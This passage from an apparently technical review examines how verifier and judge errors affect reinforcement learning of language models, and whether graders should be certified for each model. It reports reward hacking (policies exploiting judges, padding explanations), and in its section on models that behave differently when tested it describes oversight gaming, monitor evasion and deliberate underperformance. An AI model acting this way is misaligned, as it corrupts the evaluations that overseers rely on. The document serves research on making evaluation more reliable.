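It would take less work to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every model. A standard correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, subtracts the false positive rate from the share of accepted answers and divides by J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that its estimator stays unbiased when the answers change if the judge makes only random errors, in the sense used earlier, which it calls a mild and realistic assumption.

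Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two judges and two models on exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had values of 0.53 and 0.18. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With shared error rates, the correction made it look 33 points lower with one judge and 22 points lower with the other, which was worse than using the raw verdicts. PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated the gap at 14 to 15 points.

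Fiedler's results are clear evidence that a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it grades. They don't show that which judge is best depends on the model, because Gemma 4 31B had the higher J for both models in both subjects.

A judge's error rates can also change between checkpoints of the same model. A correction based on error rates measured at step 0 will fail at step 400 if the policy has learned to exploit the judge in the meantime. These methods also estimate averages, so they are good for tracking a policy's true success rate but not for finding rare exploits, since an error that affects one answer in 10,000 hardly changes the average.

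### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies of verifier errors are hard to compare because few describe the verifier in enough detail. They propose a reporting protocol, which the table summarizes.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings and coverage, with a separate description of the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or follow a pattern; results of deliberate attempts to fool AI verifiers |
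| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; several seeds or a measure of variation |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; tests newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the rewards themselves are correct |
| Data | Checked reference answers, and the verifier's published verdicts |

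Measuring errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and end of training would reveal changes that a single test misses. The comparison runs guard against the spurious gains described earlier. The protocol doesn't include reward variance or the share of tied groups, so a verifier like the outcome-only one above could have low reported error rates on the decisions it checks and still teach the model almost nothing.

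It also doesn't say how accurate a grader must be. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But 92% wouldn't be a safe threshold, since Lyu and colleagues' model exploited a more accurate verifier.

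## Whether graders should be certified for each model

A single accuracy threshold would be the simplest rule for approving graders, but no one number seems to be safe for every model. Per-policy certification is a stricter alternative, and the case for it needs four premises to be true:

- A grader's usefulness depends on the model it trains.
- The dependence is large enough to change which grader a developer should choose.
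- Developers can measure it at an acceptable cost.
- The measurement stays valid long enough to guide a training run.

### Usefulness depends on the model

The evidence for this premise is strong. In Fiedler's experiment, a judge separated correct from wrong biology answers much better for one model than for another. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a flawed verifier ruined two models and left a third unharmed.

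In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of model from the Qwen3 family on medical questions from HealthBench, using ordinary AI judges that marked answers against rubrics. With a weak judge, LFM2 24B, the 8-billion-parameter model still ended above its starting score on hard questions, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended well below its own.

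Some flaws are present in a grader whichever model it trains. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the verifier that ignored padding overrated explanations by 0.14 to 0.31 in every setup, but the damage varied a lot. A developer could find such a flaw once, and would need to test the grader with a particular model only to learn how much harm the flaw does.

### Whether it changes the choice of grader

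General benchmarks can predict how well a grader trains a model, which weakens the case for testing every pairing of grader and model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that combines 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 models with program-checkable answers to five standard tests.

Researchers validated a benchmark for reward models by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and direct preference optimization then trained Llama to favor the top-scoring answer over another one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three models without this training. The benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' ratings, and plain accuracy on the human votes was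 the best predictor of those ratings.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of measures, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. The reward models' task was easy in one respect, because they scored only answers from the untrained Llama and none that training had produced. Frick and colleagues limit their conclusions to this model and algorithm.

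*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test of reward models. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer for most of its items, and the wrong one may be longer or better formatted. The paper compares four reward models with the policies that PPO trained on them, all starting from Tulu 2 13B. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The reported p-value of 0.07 for the higher correlation is what 12 data points would give (four reward models on three kinds of task), so chance could explain even that correlation. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation with PPO results for another benchmark, which tests whether a reward model's internal representations encode qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

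Five reward models appear both in RM-Bench's published top 20 and in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Llama's rating before training was 1178.

| Reward model | RM-Bench score | Llama's rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1 | 1204 |

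The reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained the most popular model. This is limited evidence, because there were only five reward models and their scores were within three points of one another. The two experiments also have different goals. RM-Bench penalizes a preference for style over substance, while Arena visitors may reward style, and a general score applies only where its definition of a good answer does. Still, a developer who picked the top scorer here would have gained nothing with these voters.

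#### Judges that were interchangeable

The most direct evidence against the premise comes from AI judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, used three different judges to train Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. The table gives the trained models' scores on hard prompts and creative writing from ArenaHard and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning. The error counts come from a separate check of 100 verdicts against human labels, which did not include Qwen3-32B.

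| Training judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Hard prompts | Creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 1 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 18 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Qwen3-235B graded leniently and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded strictly, yet the models they trained scored within 2 points of each other on every test. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the final results, but the model it had trained didn't score higher.

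Zhang and colleagues credit their rubrics, which state the required content so that the judge only has to check whether it is there. The standard run lasted only 60 steps, which may also have been too short for exploits to emerge.

QUBRIC adapts the training data to the policy. It keeps only prompts that the initial policy passes 20% to 50% of the time, and it writes rubrics by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's own. In a separate comparison, removing the filter lowered the score on hard prompts from 76.5 to 69.7, a bigger change than any switch of judge produced. This adaptation may not have to be repeated for each model, since the same data also improved GLM-4.5-Air, which is from a different model family.

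#### Small losses and occasional failures

Plesner and colleagues also found that a cheap judge is often good enough. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge for every medical, legal and financial test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1 point lower than with the best judge for each test. This achieved 95% of the available improvement, though the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results. Under a rule that favored the cheapest acceptable judge, scores were 2.7 points lower on average and 6.2 lower on the full medical test.

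Agreement with stronger judges didn't reliably identify the best judge for training. On the full medical test, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but when Qwen3 8B judged the training of another copy of itself, that copy finished below its starting score. The researchers didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

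None of this shows that the ranking of graders stays the same from one model to another. The Arena experiment, the RM-Bench experiment and QUBRIC's comparison of judges each used a single policy. In both earlier experiments that trained several policies with the same reward models, the ranking changed, although in one the RewardBench leader was still the best choice for most policies.

The dependence therefore gives developers a better reason to reject bad graders than to search for the best one. Rejecting a grader that would make the model worse can keep a whole training run from being wasted, while picking the ideal grader for each model may gain a point or two, which a small test can't detect. Malik and colleagues found that decent reward models, apart from the mismatched ones, trained policies of similar quality, and they cite an earlier study with the same result.

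### What it costs to test each model

Plesner and colleagues' figures give a rough cost estimate for small models. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. A training run produces about 96,000 answers, so Opus would cost about $12,800 as the training judge and Gemma about $43. A developer could train with Gemma and have Opus label 1,000 answers at each of five checkpoints, which would add about $670.

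Comparing full training runs takes much more compute. One run took about 24 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, so trying 12 judges would take nearly 290. That is manageable at this size, but larger models need more compute, and Frick and colleagues call such comparisons prohibitively expensive. A general test can first reduce the number of judges to compare. Plesner's team screened 52 judges on fixed answers and chose 12 for further experiments.

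These prices apply only if a trustworthy reference judge exists. The same paper cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no stronger than the model it grades can at most halve the number of true labels needed. Developers of the strongest models often have no stronger judge available, so they need experts or tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Certification therefore costs more for frontier models than for models that lag behind the best judges.

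### How long a result lasts

This premise has the weakest support. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge stayed accurate throughout a short run. But GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as training went on in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, as did the near-miss verifier in Egashira and colleagues' study. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes the same problem outside language models.

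A test before training can therefore justify starting a run but not finishing it. A certificate would need an expiry point, and the developer would have to test again to extend it. Testing every 50 steps of a 500-step run, with 300 labeled answers each time, takes 3,000 labels. Opus could supply them for about $400 at the prices above. Experts who spent five minutes on each answer would need 250 hours. An exploit that the model learned between tests could still do damage before the next one.

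### Exact checkers

Some graders have error rates that don't depend on the model they grade. Barring software bugs, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a model can't get an invalid proof accepted by making it more persuasive. The remaining weakness is the *specification*, the formal statement of what the model must prove or build. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

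*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in checker proves whether a program meets its specification. The average validation reward was only 0.022 before training, and the model quickly learned to earn more. According to the paper, a rising reward shows success with the checking process, but not necessarily progress on the original tasks.

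Rules for AI agents can have the same weakness. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a program blocks an agent's actions when they break a written rule. The paper recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the program to see whether it blocks actions that the tasks require. The program applied its rules perfectly, but this check showed that some of the rules for travel, banking and office tasks were wrong. Of 71 training runs that succeeded but appeared to break a rule, 26 appeared to do so only because of these faults.

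Software test suites are not exact in this sense. Arunkumar's team cites an audit by Rajan in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, accepted an incorrect fix.

Measuring a proof checker's error rate separately for each model would waste effort. People should review the specification. Whether a model succeeds often enough to learn still depends on the model, and a short pilot can check whether it does.

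### What a certificate would state

The contents below combine published proposals and are not an existing standard. They draw mainly on Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol, Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance, and Arunkumar and colleagues' advice to check a verifier before training for ranking errors and a tendency to overrate answers.

| Part | What it would state |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact version, instructions, rubrics and settings, including how many rubric items it marks at once |
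| Model | Name and checkpoint |
| Prompts | Source, subject and difficulty for this model |
| Optimization budget | Algorithm, answers per prompt, number of steps and largest allowed KL divergence |
| Errors | False positive and false negative rates with intervals, broken down by kind of answer |
| Training signal | Reward variance and share of tied groups |
| Stress tests | Results of best-of-N sampling and pilot runs, with the number of seeds |
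| Labels | Who or what supplied them, and how often they are wrong |
| Expiry | Events that void the certificate |

A hypothetical certificate might cover the use of one version of a judge to train one checkpoint on medical questions, for up to 200 steps and a KL divergence of up to 10. It might list a false positive rate of 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%, and long answers as the judge's weak point, but it couldn't guarantee that the judge has no exploits.

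The Chatbot Arena experiment offers some support for reporting more than a reward model's average accuracy. Accuracy in the model's weaker prompt categories predicted the outcome slightly better than the average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

A certificate should become void if the grader version, prompts or algorithm changes, if the KL divergence exceeds the limit, or if someone discovers an exploit. A new grader version can change scores substantially. When Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable, Zhang and colleagues had to re-evaluate their models with Sonnet 4.6. The untrained policy's score on PLawBench dropped from 54.0 to 37.1, and the gain from QUBRIC training shrank from 8.9 points to 4.2.

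### Other ways to protect a run

A more robust grader helps every model that trains on it, so the developer only has to make the improvement once. One way to make a grader more robust is to state the required content in the rubric. In the QUBRIC study, judges' chance-corrected agreement with a reference judge averaged 0.72 on rubric items that did this and 0.61 on items that relied on the judge's own knowledge, though there were only 59 items of the second kind. But robustness is hard to establish in general, and Lyu and colleagues' experiments showed that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

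Limits on optimization, such as a KL penalty or a fixed number of steps, need no new labels, but they give up some improvement when the grader is good. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier, so developers still have to decide when to stop. The model-specific test can help set that limit.

Continuous auditing deals directly with change during training. A certificate that expires every 50 steps does nearly the same thing, but it also fixes in advance which results would stop the run. Without such a rule, a developer who has already paid for most of a run may be tempted to explain away a bad audit.

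Developers have to test the finished model anyway, and doing so measures what they ultimately care about. For a short, cheap run, that test alone may be enough. For a long run, the result comes after the money is spent, and if it is poor, it may not show whether the grader was the cause. *No Free Checker* notes that researchers rarely report both a verifier's agreement with people and the improvement it produces, so a disappointing model often can't be traced to a measured flaw.

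A developer who looks only at overall scores can also miss the damage. Arunkumar and colleagues took a model that had learned to exploit its verifier by padding its explanations, and tested it on real access policies it hadn't seen in training. It had the highest overall score of the models they compared, 0.779, because citing nearly every feature worked well on those policies, but its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest.

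### Models that behave differently when tested

All of these tests assume that a model gives the same kinds of answers during a test as during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes ways this assumption can fail. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, beyond simply doing the task. It becomes *oversight gaming* if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result's intended meaning. Astra could also deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being detected. OpenAI says its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them.

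If a model behaved well only in tests it recognized, the grader would be certified on answers it rarely sees in training. Developers can reduce this risk by labeling a random sample of training answers, chosen after the model has written them, so that the model has no separate test to recognize. This wouldn't help if the model held back certain behavior throughout training and showed it only after release. Testing only the finished model is riskier, because the model can often tell those tests apart from ordinary use more easily.

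### What laboratories disclose

Leading laboratories publish much more about their models than about the graders used to train them. Anthropic's system card for one of its Claude models includes sections on monitoring the model's behavior during training and on evaluations of reward hacking. Such monitoring and evaluations can reveal the consequences of a bad grader, but they test the model rather than the grader.

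OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, and it monitors the model's actions and reasoning. These measures also apply to the model covered by the system card. According to the card, its scores generally aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, partly because graders change over time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's alignment improvements extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning." It doesn't describe the change or give error rates for the graders, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the new grading was more accurate, distinguished better among Astra's answers, or was harder to exploit.
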